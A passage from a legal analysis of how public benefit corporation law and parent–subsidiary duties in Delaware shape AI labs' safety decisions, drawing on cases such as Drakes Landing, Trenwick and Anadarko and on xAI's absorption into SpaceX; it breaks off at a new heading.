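Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises PBCs, suggests that under Cook's reasoning about the three interests, directors might be able to defend themselves by showing that they had considered any one of them, even if they ignored the others. The balancing requirement would then mean almost nothing. Cook did not need to go that far, because the plaintiffs had pleaded nothing about two of the three interests. Their complaint used the words "public benefit" only once, to describe MPower's corporate form.

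The firm also cautions that the conclusions about *Revlon* do not bind future courts. Another law firm, Wachtell Lipton (2026), wrote that choosing the PBC form is "not a free pass". Both firms recommend that directors keep a record showing they considered each interest.

The ruling makes it easier for an AI lab to turn down a rich buyer. Some lawyers call the PBC form a "sweet pill", a takeover defence that lets directors refuse a high bid from a buyer who won't support the mission. The directors of an AGI lab could cite *Drakes Landing* if they sold to a careful buyer for less money or refused to sell.

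### Why the freedom works both ways

The safe harbour can protect directors whichever interest they favour. In the earlier example, one board might delay its model for three months of tests and give up $1 billion, while another might read the same safety report, discuss it for an hour and release the model that afternoon. If both boards were informed and disinterested, the safe harbour would probably protect them, because a reasonable person could defend either choice.

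A stricter rule than Delaware's would be hard to write. If a court could overrule a board for giving safety too little weight, it could presumably also overrule one for giving shareholders too little. Directors who wanted to put the mission first would then risk lawsuits from investors. Delaware avoided this by leaving the balance to the directors, but that gives the mission little protection from directors who care mostly about money.

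Release from *Revlon* lets directors hold out for a buyer who will look after the mission. In MPower's case, the committee had no duty to get the best price, and it handed control to two lenders without anyone having to show that it had considered students. It may well have considered them, and a company that runs out of cash can't lend to anyone. But the plaintiffs wanted a better deal for their shares, and nobody in the case argued for the student borrowers.

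Directors' freedom has some limits. Cook thought a plaintiff could conceivably show bad faith by alleging that directors "utterly failed to attempt" to balance the interests, although he noted that section 365(c) might still rule out damages. A board that never discussed its mission would therefore be taking a risk, but it would be much harder to challenge one that discussed the mission at every meeting and then always chose the more profitable option, particularly if it kept good minutes, as the law firms advised.

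### The dispute over whether the form matters

Strine argued that benefit corporation statutes could change the system of accountability in which managers work. According to Posner's summary of his essay, he thought it naive to expect directors of ordinary companies to look after groups other than shareholders when the law and the shareholders push them the other way. He considered the PBC a more effective approach. He also valued the PBC statute's requirement that directors balance interests, which, as Murray notes, he contrasted with older state laws that merely allow directors to consider other groups.

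Greenfield (2014), in *A Skeptic's View*, replied that ordinary directors already have this freedom. A board can give to charity, pay its workers more or cut pollution without fearing a lawsuit, and most states allow this in their company statutes. He cited Massachusetts, which lets directors consider employees, suppliers, customers and the economy of the region.

Greenfield's argument is strong for everyday decisions, because courts rarely question a board that can give some business reason for its generosity. It is weaker in Delaware when directors openly put something ahead of profit. In *Drakes Landing*, Cook restated the rule that directors of an ordinary company may consider other groups only as a means of benefiting shareholders. If an AGI lab wanted to give up a great deal of revenue to protect the public, with no prospect of earning it back, its directors would be safer in a PBC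 than in an ordinary company. The PBC's advantage would be greater if they were also selling the company.

Other critics accept that the form allows directors to pursue a public benefit but doubt that they will. *Can Entity Law Cure* (2025) argues that benefit corporation statutes, like existing company law, merely let directors choose whether to follow their consciences. It says the statutes create a false impression of reform without changing the economic incentives that make companies behave badly.

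Fisch and Solomon (2021), in *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation*, compared the rights of shareholders in PBCs and ordinary companies and found them almost identical. In both, only shareholders elect and remove directors, vote on mergers and approve charter amendments, including any that would end PBC status. They conclude that a PBC's commitment to its mission is only as strong as its shareholders' willingness to put social value alongside or ahead of profit.

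Fisch and Solomon also argue that lawsuits will rarely help. The shareholders large enough to sue are often institutions that manage other people's money, and they have little reason to go to court to make a company spend more on its mission. This argument fits unlisted companies better than listed ones, because Delaware's alternative threshold of $2 million in stock would let a much smaller and more idealistic investor sue a listed PBC. Fisch and Solomon discuss only the 2% threshold.

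Fisch and Solomon would require PBCs to name a purpose that outsiders can assess, and make it harder for PBCs to turn back into ordinary companies. Strine and Greenfield disagree mostly about what directors are allowed to do, while Fisch and Solomon are more concerned with what shareholders will let directors do. For a lab with a dominant parent, the shareholders are the greater worry.

### What PBCs have promised

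Fisch and Solomon read the charters of the four Delaware PBCs then listed on a stock exchange and the ten largest backed by venture capital. They found most of the stated purposes too vague to enforce. Lemonade, an insurer, aimed to become "the world's most loved insurance company". Veeva, a software company, promised to help make the industries it serves more productive and to create high-quality jobs.

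Only one company in the sample, MPower, was judged to have an objectively measurable purpose, which was lending to students from low-income backgrounds. The shareholders who later sued MPower could have checked whether the financing was likely to increase or reduce that lending, but they did not mention the purpose in their complaint. Stating a purpose precisely in the charter evidently doesn't help much when the people who can sue are interested in something else.

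Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, studied a later and larger group. He collected the charters of all 19 PBCs that had traded on a stock exchange by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies set up to buy other businesses. He matched each with 20 ordinary companies of similar size that had been listed for the same number of years, for a total of 359 charters.

Only four of the 19 PBCs required a supermajority vote to end their PBC status or change their stated benefit. Of the other 15, 13 required a supermajority to change other parts of the charter but did not use one to protect the mission. Nine of the 19 had dual-class shares, which usually give founders extra votes. This can protect a mission from outside investors, but only while the founders still believe in it.

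Sixteen of the companies had obtained B Lab's certificate for themselves or a subsidiary. Yet their scores from agencies that rate environmental and social performance did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary companies. With only 19 PBCs in the sample, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

Dammann is more hopeful than Fisch and Solomon. PBCs whose law firms had more experience with the form tended to have stronger commitments in their charters. He infers that practice may improve on its own and advises lawmakers to wait before tightening the rules. The founders of an AGI lab have less reason to wait, because they can put stronger commitments in their charter now.

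### What PBCs have reported

Studies have found that most benefit corporations do not publish benefit reports, even where the law requires it. In July 2014 Murray looked for reports from 123 benefit corporations in Virginia, New York, California and Hawaii that had formed by the end of 2012. Twenty-three no longer existed or were inactive. Of the remaining 100, only eight had a report. He had expected between 30% and 60% to comply.

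Some of the companies may have existed only on paper. Twenty-four had no website, and 22 of those never answered his messages. But leaving out those 22 would raise the rate only to about 10%. One manager told him that her company had not written a report because it had no revenue yet, though the law has no such exception. Most states had no specific penalty for failing to report.

Later studies found much the same. Fisch and Solomon cite Eric Franklin Amarante, who found the required report on the websites of one of 697 benefit corporations in Nevada. They also cite more recent work in which most compliance rates were still well below 20%. Wilburn and Wilburn (2019), in *Benefit Corporations*, examined 1,530 companies and found that most had published no report. A few had excellent reports, but those companies had focused on social responsibility before they adopted the legal form or had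 held B Lab's certificate.

These figures are some evidence that nobody was making the companies follow even a simple rule. They are poor evidence of how the companies behaved, because a company can serve its mission without writing about it. The figures come mainly from small businesses in states that require publication. Delaware PBCs are harder to study this way because they can send their reports only to shareholders.

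### What investors make of the form

If the balancing requirement regularly cost shareholders money, investors might avoid PBCs. Chen and Mezzanotti tested this with data on all the PBCs registered in Delaware by the end of 2024, more than 6,000 of them. They found that 11.2% of PBC startups raised venture capital within three years of founding, compared with 5.6% of ordinary Delaware startups. The gap remained when they controlled for industry, location and year, and when they excluded investors who specialise in social impact.

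They attribute much of the gap to investors who care about more than returns. Funds with stated social goals were more likely to invest in PBCs. Investment in PBCs fell in states that barred public pension funds from considering social and environmental factors, which would be surprising if the form were just better for profits. Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, in *The Future or Fancy?*, had earlier suggested another explanation, that venture investors accept PBCs but may treat the status as secondary in their decisions.

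Chen and Mezzanotti reject the idea that PBC investments are window-dressing, because PBCs with venture capital raised similar amounts to other startups and did at least as well when their investors sold their stakes. This shows that investors took the companies seriously as businesses. It is weaker evidence that the companies took their missions seriously, since a PBC that ignored its mission could still have made money for its investors. Chen and Mezzanotti also say that, because directors have wide discretion, there is no guarantee that a PBC will operate differently from an ordinary company.

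## An AI lab as an ordinary subsidiary, and the case of xAI

A PBC's directors may give up some profit for the mission. The directors of an ordinary company with a single owner can do this only if the owner agrees, because Delaware law requires them to run the company for that owner. If they think a new AI model is too dangerous to release and the parent disagrees, the parent's decision normally prevails. Such decisions therefore depend on the parent's directors and whoever elects them.

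Musk's AI lab, xAI, began in 2023 as a benefit corporation, gave up that status about a year later, and became an ordinary subsidiary of SpaceX in February 2026.

### The rule in *Anadarko*

The leading Delaware case involves Panhandle Eastern, a natural gas pipeline company, and Anadarko, its wholly owned oil and gas exploration subsidiary. In August 1986 Panhandle's board decided to distribute Anadarko's shares to Panhandle's shareholders, which would make Anadarko independent on 1 October. Investors could trade the shares in advance from 8 September, and they traded about three million before the distribution.

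Panhandle also wanted better terms in its gas contracts with Anadarko. Anadarko's board met to vote on the new terms on 30 September, the last day of Panhandle's ownership. Anadarko later complained that they cut the price of its gas, settled Panhandle's debts to it for less than ten cents on the dollar, and made it cover a possible Panhandle liability of several billion dollars to Algeria's state oil company. Anadarko's general counsel warned the directors that they owed a duty to the people who were about to own the company. Three directors who held senior posts at Panhandle or its subsidiaries outvoted the other two and left the board the next day. Their successors voted unanimously to cancel the contracts, and Anadarko sued.

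The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against Anadarko in *Anadarko Petroleum Corp. v. Panhandle Eastern Corp* (Walsh, 1988). Panhandle was Anadarko's only shareholder until 1 October, so the directors owed their duty to Panhandle and its shareholders, even though the agreements were obviously one-sided. If they had also owed a duty to the future shareholders, Panhandle and its three directors would have had to prove that the terms were entirely fair. Panhandle had also warned investors in writing that the contracts would probably get worse for Anadarko.

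When Anadarko asked for a rehearing, the court replied that its ruling covered only the claim about future shareholders. The broader rule, that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary serve the parent, was hardly in dispute. Anadarko itself accepted that a parent owes no fiduciary duty to such a subsidiary.

The case shows the risk to founders who sell their lab on the understanding that it will become independent later. Until then, the parent could move the best researchers to its own staff or take over the rights to the lab's models, and the lab's directors would have no duty to object. If anyone else owned shares, even employees with only 5%, the directors would have to consider those shareholders too, although only as investors.

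### *Trenwick* and the parent's strategy

Unlike the subsidiary in *Anadarko*, which was leaving its group, the one in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Trenwick America Litigation Trust v. Ernst & Young, LLP, et al* (2006) stayed with its parent, which led it into bankruptcy.

Trenwick was an insurance group that bought three other insurers in about two years. Its main American subsidiary, Trenwick America, helped support the parent's borrowing by becoming a primary guarantor of $260 million of a $490 million line of credit and taking over about $190 million of the parent's other debt. Claims on the group's policies then far exceeded its estimates, and the parent and Trenwick America both filed for bankruptcy in 2003. A trust acting for Trenwick America sued the former directors of both companies.

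Strine, then a judge on the court, dismissed the case. He wrote that wholly owned subsidiaries "are expected to operate for the benefit of their parent corporations". A subsidiary's board may therefore support the parent's strategy and need not repeat the parent's deliberations before helping with an acquisition. The Delaware Supreme Court (2007) affirmed the judgment for the reasons Strine gave.

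Strine was writing about acquisitions and debt, but his reasoning would probably also apply to an AI product. If the parent's board decided to release a new model after reading its safety report, the lab's directors could probably carry out the decision without their own inquiry. According to the law firm Morris James, directors of a wholly owned subsidiary are not liable for following the parent's directions, at least when these are not "blatantly improper".

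### When a subsidiary's directors can refuse

Strine made an exception for a board that believes the parent's strategy would make the subsidiary violate its legal obligations. Safety laws can therefore constrain a parent in a way that a subsidiary's mission statement can't. If a statute requires a lab to test a model before release, the lab's directors can refuse an order to skip the test. If only the lab's own safety policy requires the test, the parent can have the policy rewritten.

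The directors' duties also change if the subsidiary becomes insolvent, meaning that it cannot pay its debts. Shareholders then have little left to lose, and Strine wrote that the creditors' interests become the company's principal objective. The directors can still take business risks to try to recover more money for the creditors. Earlier in 2006, a federal bankruptcy court in Delaware had gone further, ruling in *Scott Acquisition* that directors of an insolvent subsidiary owe duties to the subsidiary itself as well as to its creditors (Salazar, 2006, *Trenwick America*).

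Creditors can also challenge a parent that strips assets out of a subsidiary, and they can negotiate strict terms before they lend. These protections do little to protect a lab's mission, because a lender who fears losing its money may want the lab to release its next model even sooner than the parent does.

In *First American v. Al-Nahyan* (1998), another federal court, a district court in Washington, disagreed with the general rule. It concluded that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary owe fiduciary duties to the subsidiary itself, though it called the question a "perplexing issue" and hoped for more debate. The case arose from the scandal over BCCI, an international bank that had secretly gained control of the American banking group First American. A court would understandably want a subsidiary's directors to resist an owner like that.

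A lab's directors could not safely rely on *Al-Nahyan* in Delaware, because the state's supreme court endorsed *Trenwick* nine years after *Al-Nahyan* was decided. Even if they could, *Al-Nahyan* might not do much to protect a lab's mission. An ordinary company's purpose is usually any lawful business, so directors who owed loyalty only to the lab could still conclude that the most profitable course was best for it. The parent could also replace directors who resisted its wishes.

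### What the parent's board owes its shareholders

The parent's directors answer to the parent's shareholders. In *Trenwick*, Strine wrote that directors "are expected to seek profit for stockholders, even at risk of failure". Two other Delaware cases help show how far a board can depart from seeking profit in order to benefit the public.

*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) concerned Craigslist, a classified advertising website that Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled and ran largely as a public service, with most advertisements free. eBay, a minority shareholder, had started a competing site. Newmark and Buckmaster responded with several defensive measures, including a "poison pill" that would have diluted eBay's stake if eBay bought more shares or sold its stake to a large buyer. They said they wanted to protect Craigslist's culture, even after their deaths.

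The Court of Chancery struck down Craigslist's poison pill. It held that people who choose to run a for-profit corporation and take another investor's money cannot use such a defence to pursue a policy that openly rejects shareholder value. But eBay had not challenged the free advertisements, and the court did not order Craigslist to charge for them. The ruling threatens directors who use their power against a fellow shareholder much more than those who spend generously on the public.

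In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), James McRitchie, a shareholder of Facebook's owner, Meta, argued for protecting the public on the basis of shareholders' own interests. He pointed out that most people who own Meta shares also own shares in many other companies. If Meta earned more by harming society, the damage to the rest of the economy could cost these investors more than they gained from Meta. He argued that Meta's directors should therefore consider shareholders' whole portfolios.

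The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim, holding that directors owe their duty to shareholders as investors in that company, whatever else the shareholders own. This matters for AGI because a serious accident could damage thousands of companies at once. A pension fund with shares in all of them would have good financial reasons to want a cautious lab, but it could not sue the parent's directors for ignoring its other holdings.

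Directors still have a lot of discretion under the business judgment rule. A board can pay for safety research because it expects fewer lawsuits, more trust from customers or easier relations with regulators. It can also look beyond the next quarter. A court normally won't check whether the research paid for itself. It would be riskier for directors to record that they expect the spending to make shareholders permanently poorer and want to do it anyway.

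### An example of a delayed model

Suppose a listed company owns all of an AI lab. The lab's directors want to delay a new model for six months of safety tests, which would cost $2 billion in profit. They estimate that the model has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident if they release it now and a 2% chance if they test it first.

If an accident would cost the parent $40 billion in damages and lost business, the delay is worth 8% of that, or $3.2 billion, to its shareholders. The parent's board can approve the delay on financial grounds alone, and so can the lab's directors if the parent leaves the decision to them.

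Now suppose that an accident would cost the parent only $10 billion and other people $90 billion. The delay would save the parent $0.8 billion on average and everyone else $7.2 billion. The combined saving is well above the delay's $2 billion cost, so society would benefit, but the parent's shareholders would lose $1.2 billion.

The parent's board could probably still approve the delay. Nobody knows the chance of an accident precisely, and a director could reasonably argue that the lab's reputation is worth more than the calculation assumes. A court would be unlikely to interfere. But the board could just as easily order the release, and the lab's directors would then have to comply unless the release was illegal. The $7.2 billion would not give anyone outside the company a claim against either board.

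A parent may still have reasons to be careful. A large company may have more to lose from an accident than a small lab, because a scandal can damage all its businesses. A rich parent can also afford to wait when an independent lab would run out of money. But in both cases the caution depends on the parent's interests, which can change, and the lab's own directors have no power to make the parent stay careful.

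### xAI before SpaceX

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation. Nevada law requires such companies to pursue a general public benefit, meaning a material positive effect on society and the environment as a whole. Directors must consider the company's effects on employees, customers and the community as well as on shareholders, and the company must report on its performance every year.

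xAI was no longer a benefit corporation by 9 May 2024, according to Nevada state records that CNBC obtained and reported in August 2025. In May 2024, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission. xAI dropped its benefit status almost two years before SpaceX bought the company, which shows that a founder who controls a company can end that status without pressure from a parent.

The later changes appear in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its public share sale. On 28 March 2025, xAI acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter. SpaceX acquired the combined company on 2 February 2026. SpaceX describes both deals as transactions between businesses "under common control", because Musk controlled all of them.

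Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited people familiar with the second deal who said it valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, which made xAI a fifth of the combined value. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reported that xAI had billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. SpaceX investors other than Musk therefore had some reason to ask whether the price was fair. In Delaware, directors who stand on both sides of a deal may have to prove that it was fair, but SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so Delaware decisions are only a guide to its directors' duties.

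### SpaceX as a parent

In 2018 Karpathy suggested that OpenAI use Tesla as its "cash cow". Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, came to play a similar role for xAI. The figures below come from SpaceX, which recalculated its 2025 accounts as if it had already owned xAI and X. Its AI business includes both xAI and X.

| SpaceX business | Revenue, 2025 | Operating profit or loss, 2025 | Capital spending, 2025 | Capital spending, January–March 2026 |
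|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | $4.1 billion | −$0.7 billion | $3.8 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Connectivity, mainly Starlink | $11.4 billion | $4.4 billion | $4.2 billion | $1.3 billion |
| AI | $3.2 billion | −$6.4 billion | $12.7 billion | $7.7 billion |

SpaceX lost $2.6 billion in 2025, but would have made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion without its AI business. In the first three months of 2026, it spent $7.7 billion of capital on AI, which was about three-quarters of its total capital spending and more than the whole company's revenue of $4.7 billion. Even a very successful satellite business could not pay for AI on that scale by itself.

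SpaceX therefore turned to public investors, offering about 556 million shares at $135 each in June 2026 (*Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). That comes to about $75 billion, not counting any extra shares the banks could buy. The company estimated its potential market at $28.5 trillion and attributed $26.5 trillion of that to AI. Investors who believed the estimate were buying mainly an AI company and would expect a return from its AI.

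These investors have little power over how SpaceX pursues that return. Class A shares, which SpaceX sold to the public, carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. If one person held 32 of a company's 100 shares, all of them Class B, and everyone else held Class A, that person would have 320 of the 388 votes, or about 82%.

SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the offering. Class B shareholders elect a majority of the board, and Musk can choose those directors as long as he holds most of the Class B votes. With a majority of all the votes, he can choose the remaining directors too. He is also the chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer. Nasdaq exempts companies with a controlling shareholder from some of its governance rules, and SpaceX planned to use such exemptions.

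In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever refused to give Musk control of OpenAI, which he said would be temporary. He has much firmer control of xAI through SpaceX, and the xAI staff who might have objected have no comparable vote.

The other shareholders can sell their shares. SpaceX's shares fell more than 8% in late trading on 4 August 2026, after its first quarterly report as a listed company, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed by $18B* (2026). Revenue and earnings were better than analysts had expected, but capital spending was billions of dollars higher than they had expected. A falling share price can make raising money more expensive and reduces the founder's wealth, but it cannot remove a director. Nothing about the fall suggests that investors were worried about safety, and they could react the same way to a parent company that spent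 too much on safety tests.

### Whether xAI is still a separate company

xAI became a different kind of company around the time of the merger. In its prospectus of 3 June 2026, SpaceX gives its name as X.AI Holdings LLC and its earlier name as X.AI Holdings Corp. An LLC, or limited liability company, gives its owners' protection from its debts much as a corporation does, but they set most of its internal rules in a private agreement. In Delaware, such an agreement can even remove the managers' fiduciary duties. A single owner can write it alone.

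Musk had already written on 6 May that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" and become SpaceXAI, according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). After the share sale, dev.ua's *Elon Musk liquidated xAI and created SpaceXAI* (2026) described the legal merger as complete, citing a Business Insider report. But a company profile on Google still lists SpaceXAI as a wholly owned subsidiary. Such profiles are often out of date, but dev.ua's report is second-hand. SpaceX may also have retired the xAI name while keeping a legal company to hold its contracts or debts. It is safest to say that xAI no longer operates separately and may no longer exist as a legal entity.

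Whether a lab is a subsidiary or a division has a limited effect on its mission. Like Regal Tube, the steel business in *Copperweld*, a lab can change from one to the other while the same owner makes the decisions. But if xAI is now a division, it has no directors of its own who could refuse an unlawful order. SpaceX would also be directly responsible for xAI's debts and for any harm its models cause, which might make SpaceX's board more careful.

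Under either arrangement, SpaceX can use the lab's equipment for the benefit of the whole group. On the day Musk announced the change, SpaceXAI said that Anthropic, a competing lab, would get access to Colossus 1, one of SpaceXAI's largest supercomputers. Heavy AI costs give a company an obvious reason to rent out such computers, though a lab determined to reach AGI first might have kept them for its own research.

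### What SpaceX promises about AI

In its prospectus, SpaceX states a three-part mission: settling other planets, learning "the true nature of the universe", and carrying consciousness beyond the solar system. The second part resembles xAI's stated aim. SpaceX links it to Grok, xAI's family of AI models, which it describes as "truth-seeking". It defines this as pursuing what is objectively true, based on evidence, logic and first principles.

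This aim concerns what AI should find out, with little about who should benefit or what risks are acceptable. SpaceX comes closer to OpenAI's kind of mission when it writes that it wants AI to become "a force for human flourishing and a benefit to civilization". But that sentence ends a passage about electricity, in which SpaceX argues that data centres on Earth are straining power grids and that it should put them in orbit. It hopes to start deploying them there as early as 2028. The danger it contrasts with human flourishing is the depletion of Earth's resources.

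A mission statement in a prospectus has less legal force than a purpose clause in a charter. It does not give SpaceX's directors a duty to the public, and SpaceX can change it without outside approval. Investors may be able to sue if the prospectus misleads them, but their claim would be for losses on their shares. xAI's aim has survived the merger because Musk still believes in it, or at least finds it useful.

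### The Tesla shareholders' claim to xAI

In June 2024 the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and two other Tesla shareholders sued Musk and Tesla's directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery, asking it to make Musk hand over his stake in xAI to Tesla. They alleged that Musk had promoted Tesla to investors as an AI company while building a competing AI business for himself. They also accused him of diverting staff and scarce Nvidia chips from Tesla, and the board of letting him do it.

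The claim relies on an old rule that directors and officers may not take for themselves a business opportunity that belongs to their company. In *Guth v. Loft* (1939), the president of a sweets company had bought the Pepsi-Cola business for himself and built it up with his employer's money and staff. The Delaware Supreme Court made him give his Pepsi shares to the company. Walsh cited the case in *Anadarko* as an authority on self-dealing.

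The hard part for Tesla's shareholders would be showing that xAI was Tesla's opportunity. Musk could argue that a chatbot has little to do with making cars. That argument would be harder to make because he emailed OpenAI's founders in 2018 that Tesla was the only path with any hope of competing with Google in AI. Still, Tesla had no right to every AI project its chief executive thought of, and its board may have had good reasons not to pay for this one.

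The conflict also continues because Tesla and xAI remain close. SpaceX says it is working with Tesla on Macrohard, a system of AI agents meant to imitate the work of a software company, and on a chip-making project called Terafab. Tesla and SpaceX have agreed on only a general framework for Terafab and must still negotiate each project. Musk runs both companies, and whatever Tesla pays towards a shared project saves SpaceX's shareholders the same amount.

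## How much benefit status binds when one parent owns all the shares

Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance its stockholders' financial interests with its mission. It also requires the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary to serve its parent. A PBC wholly owned by one parent falls under both rules, which conflict whenever the parent would make more money by neglecting the mission.

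No court seems to have resolved the conflict. Delaware's first decision on PBCs, *Drakes Landing*, came only in July 2026 (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, 2026). MPower, the company in that case, had many shareholders.

### The argument for each rule

The argument for balancing rests on the words of the statute. Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code requires the board of a PBC to balance the three interests and makes no exception for a company with one shareholder. Section 361 applies the rest of Delaware's company law to PBCs "except to the extent this subchapter imposes additional or different requirements". Judges created the rule that a subsidiary's directors serve the parent, so the statute should override it.

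*Drakes Landing* supports this reading, because Cook put the balancing requirement ahead of the judge-made duty to get the best price, and another judge could put it ahead of the duty to serve a parent. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo also think the requirement would bind directors of a wholly owned PBC. Even *Trenwick* leaves some room for this reading, since the balancing requirement is arguably one of the legal obligations that Strine allowed a subsidiary's board to uphold against its parent.

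The argument for the parent starts from section 365(b), under which directors owe no duty to members of the public who have an interest in the mission. Alexander, a lawyer who helped draft the statute, wrote in *The Public Benefit Corporation Guidebook* (2016) that PBC directors have broader obligations than other directors but still act "solely on behalf of the stockholders". If so, the parent, as sole stockholder, is the only party they can wrong. If it orders them to put profit first, it can't then complain that they obeyed, and nobody else has a right to complain.

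The argument from the statute is more convincing about what the directors should do. A parent that doesn't want a balancing requirement can amend the charter to remove it, so it would be odd if a simple instruction had the same effect. But the other argument is more accurate about what happens if the directors obey anyway, because the balancing requirement does very little to stop them, though it gives them a defence if they resist.

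### A model delayed at a cost of $2 billion

In the earlier example, a listed company owned an AI lab whose directors wanted to delay a new model for six months of safety tests, at a cost of $2 billion in profit. The directors of an ordinary subsidiary would have to release the model if the parent told them to.

Now suppose the lab is a Delaware PBC whose charter names safe AGI development as its public benefit, and its directors vote for the delay against the parent's wishes. They have read the safety report and have no personal stake in the outcome. A sensible person could give up $2 billion to avoid $8 billion of expected harm, most of it to the public, so the safe harbour in section 365(b) protects their vote. The parent could sue them under section 367, but it would probably lose.

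It has easier ways to get the model released.

| What the parent does | Provision | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the directors | Sections 141(k) and 228 | Its own signature on a written consent |
| Removes PBC status from the charter | Section 242(b) | A resolution of the lab's board, then its own consent |
| Merges the lab into itself | Section 253 | A resolution of the parent's board |

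The parent's simplest option is to replace the directors. The new directors would still have to balance the three interests, but the safe harbour would probably protect them too if they considered the same safety report and released the model. This might take a few days, and the lab would remain a PBC throughout. *Social Mission Impossible*, a 2023 article in the *Washington University Law Review* about benefit corporations with a single owner, predicts that many directors would give in to the threat of removal before the parent carried it out.

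The parent can remove PBC status only if the lab's board proposes the amendment. The existing directors could refuse, so the parent would probably have to replace them first. The amendment would also leave a public record, like the Nevada filings that showed xAI had given up its benefit status. A parent that values its reputation might therefore prefer to keep the status and change only the directors.

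Section 253 lets a parent that owns at least 90% of a subsidiary merge the subsidiary into itself without a vote of the subsidiary's board. The lab and its charter would cease to exist, and the lab's researchers would work in a division of the parent. This matters if the lab's directors serve staggered terms and the parent can't remove them without cause. *Social Mission Impossible* says that staggered terms would only delay the parent until the next elections, but a parent that used section 253 wouldn't have to wait for them.

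PBC status still makes some difference. In an ordinary subsidiary, the parent can tell the directors that the law requires them to follow its wishes. In a PBC, the directors have a good legal argument for refusing, and the parent may have to fire them over a safety decision. The lab's researchers would notice, and some might leave for a competitor. That risk might dissuade a parent from overruling a short delay, though probably not a delay that threatened its whole investment in AI.

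The report that a PBC owes its shareholders is even less of an obstacle, because the parent may be its only reader.

### How the two-thirds vote disappeared

Delaware originally made it hard for an existing company to become a PBC. According to Alexander, 90% of each class of shares had to approve, including shares that normally had no vote. In 2015 the state lowered this to two-thirds of the voting shares, out of concern that few companies would otherwise use the form. A PBC also needed a two-thirds vote to give up its status or change its stated benefit.

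The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 341* (2020), which the governor signed on 16 July 2020, ended these special votes. A simple majority of the outstanding shares can now turn an ordinary company into a PBC or a PBC into an ordinary one, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2020). Section 363 used to contain the two-thirds rule but now deals only with mergers involving nonprofits, so the usual rule for charter amendments in section 242 applies.

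Lawyers presented the change as helping companies become PBCs, as the title of Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law Will Make It Easier* suggests. It also made it easier to drop PBC status. Suppose a parent owns 60% of a lab and the lab's employees own 40%. Before the change, the employees could have blocked an amendment to drop PBC status, because the parent had less than the required two-thirds. Now the parent and the board it elects can pass the amendment without them.

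A two-thirds vote requirement does not protect a wholly owned lab, because a parent with all the shares can meet any voting threshold. This was true under the old law, and it would still be true if the founders wrote the requirement back into the lab's charter.

### Whether the parent's shareholders could sue

The parent is the lab's only shareholder, so only the parent clearly meets the ownership threshold for suing under section 367. The parent is very unlikely to sue the lab's directors for releasing a model when it ordered the release. *Social Mission Impossible* points out that the parent would in effect be accusing itself of mismanaging the lab.

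The parent's shareholders might instead try a double derivative suit, in which a parent company's shareholder brings a claim that belongs to the subsidiary. Suppose a pension fund owns 3% of the parent and believes that the lab's new directors released the model without considering the public at all. The claim belongs to the lab, but the parent controls the lab and won't let it sue, so the fund would ask a court for permission to sue on behalf of the parent and the lab.

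Section 367 may prevent this, because it requires plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the PBC's shares and the fund owns shares only in the parent. In 2016 Alexander noted that the statute expressly allowed derivative suits only by holders of 2% of the PBC. He thought a double derivative suit was possible but might look like a way around the threshold. Delaware amended the section in 2020, and it now bars "any individual, derivative or any other type of action" by plaintiffs with less than the required stake. The fund could reply that it is suing on behalf of the parent, which owns 100%, but the new wording makes that harder to argue.

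Even if the court accepted this, the fund would have to ask the parent's board to act, or show that asking would be futile because the board could not judge the matter impartially. According to *Social Mission Impossible*, it would then have to do the same with the lab's board. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo mention only the parent's board, but they think *Lambrecht v. O'Neal*, a 2010 Delaware Supreme Court decision on double derivative suits, may make such a claim largely impracticable. The fund would essentially have to prove that the lab's directors made an indefensible decision and that the parent's directors had no defensible reason to tolerate it, and courts defer to directors on both questions.

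### The model law in other states

B Lab's model law gives the parent's shareholders a clearer right to sue. Under its section on lawsuits, which Prince reproduces in *B Lab Statutory Model*, a person or group can sue over the mission if they owned at least 2% of a class of the benefit corporation's shares, or at least 5% of its parent, at the time of the alleged failure. The pension fund with 3% could therefore sue together with another investor who had 2%.

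Few investors own that much of a large company. If the parent were worth $1 trillion, the plaintiffs would need $50 billion of its shares. The most likely holders of such a stake are the large institutions that Fisch and Solomon thought unlikely to sue over a mission. The benefit corporation also can't be made to pay damages for failing to pursue its benefit, so the plaintiffs could spend a lot on lawyers and at best get a court order.

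Plaintiffs might have a better chance of winning under the model law than in Delaware. Alexander says the model law lets courts examine the substance of decisions that affect the public, whereas Delaware's law is mostly about whether directors followed a proper process.

California lets more people sue. Under section 14623 of its Corporations Code, any shareholder or director can sue, as can holders of 5% of the parent and anyone else named in the company's articles or bylaws. A director outvoted on a model's release could sue, at least until the parent removed her. Founders could name a safety charity in the articles to give it the right to sue. If the company broke the rules without justification, the court could also order it to pay the plaintiff's reasonable costs.

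These rights come with incorporation in California, so a lab chartered in Delaware doesn't get them by having offices in San Francisco. A parent that owns all the shares can still amend the articles to remove the charity's right to sue over later decisions.

### Terms that would bind the parent

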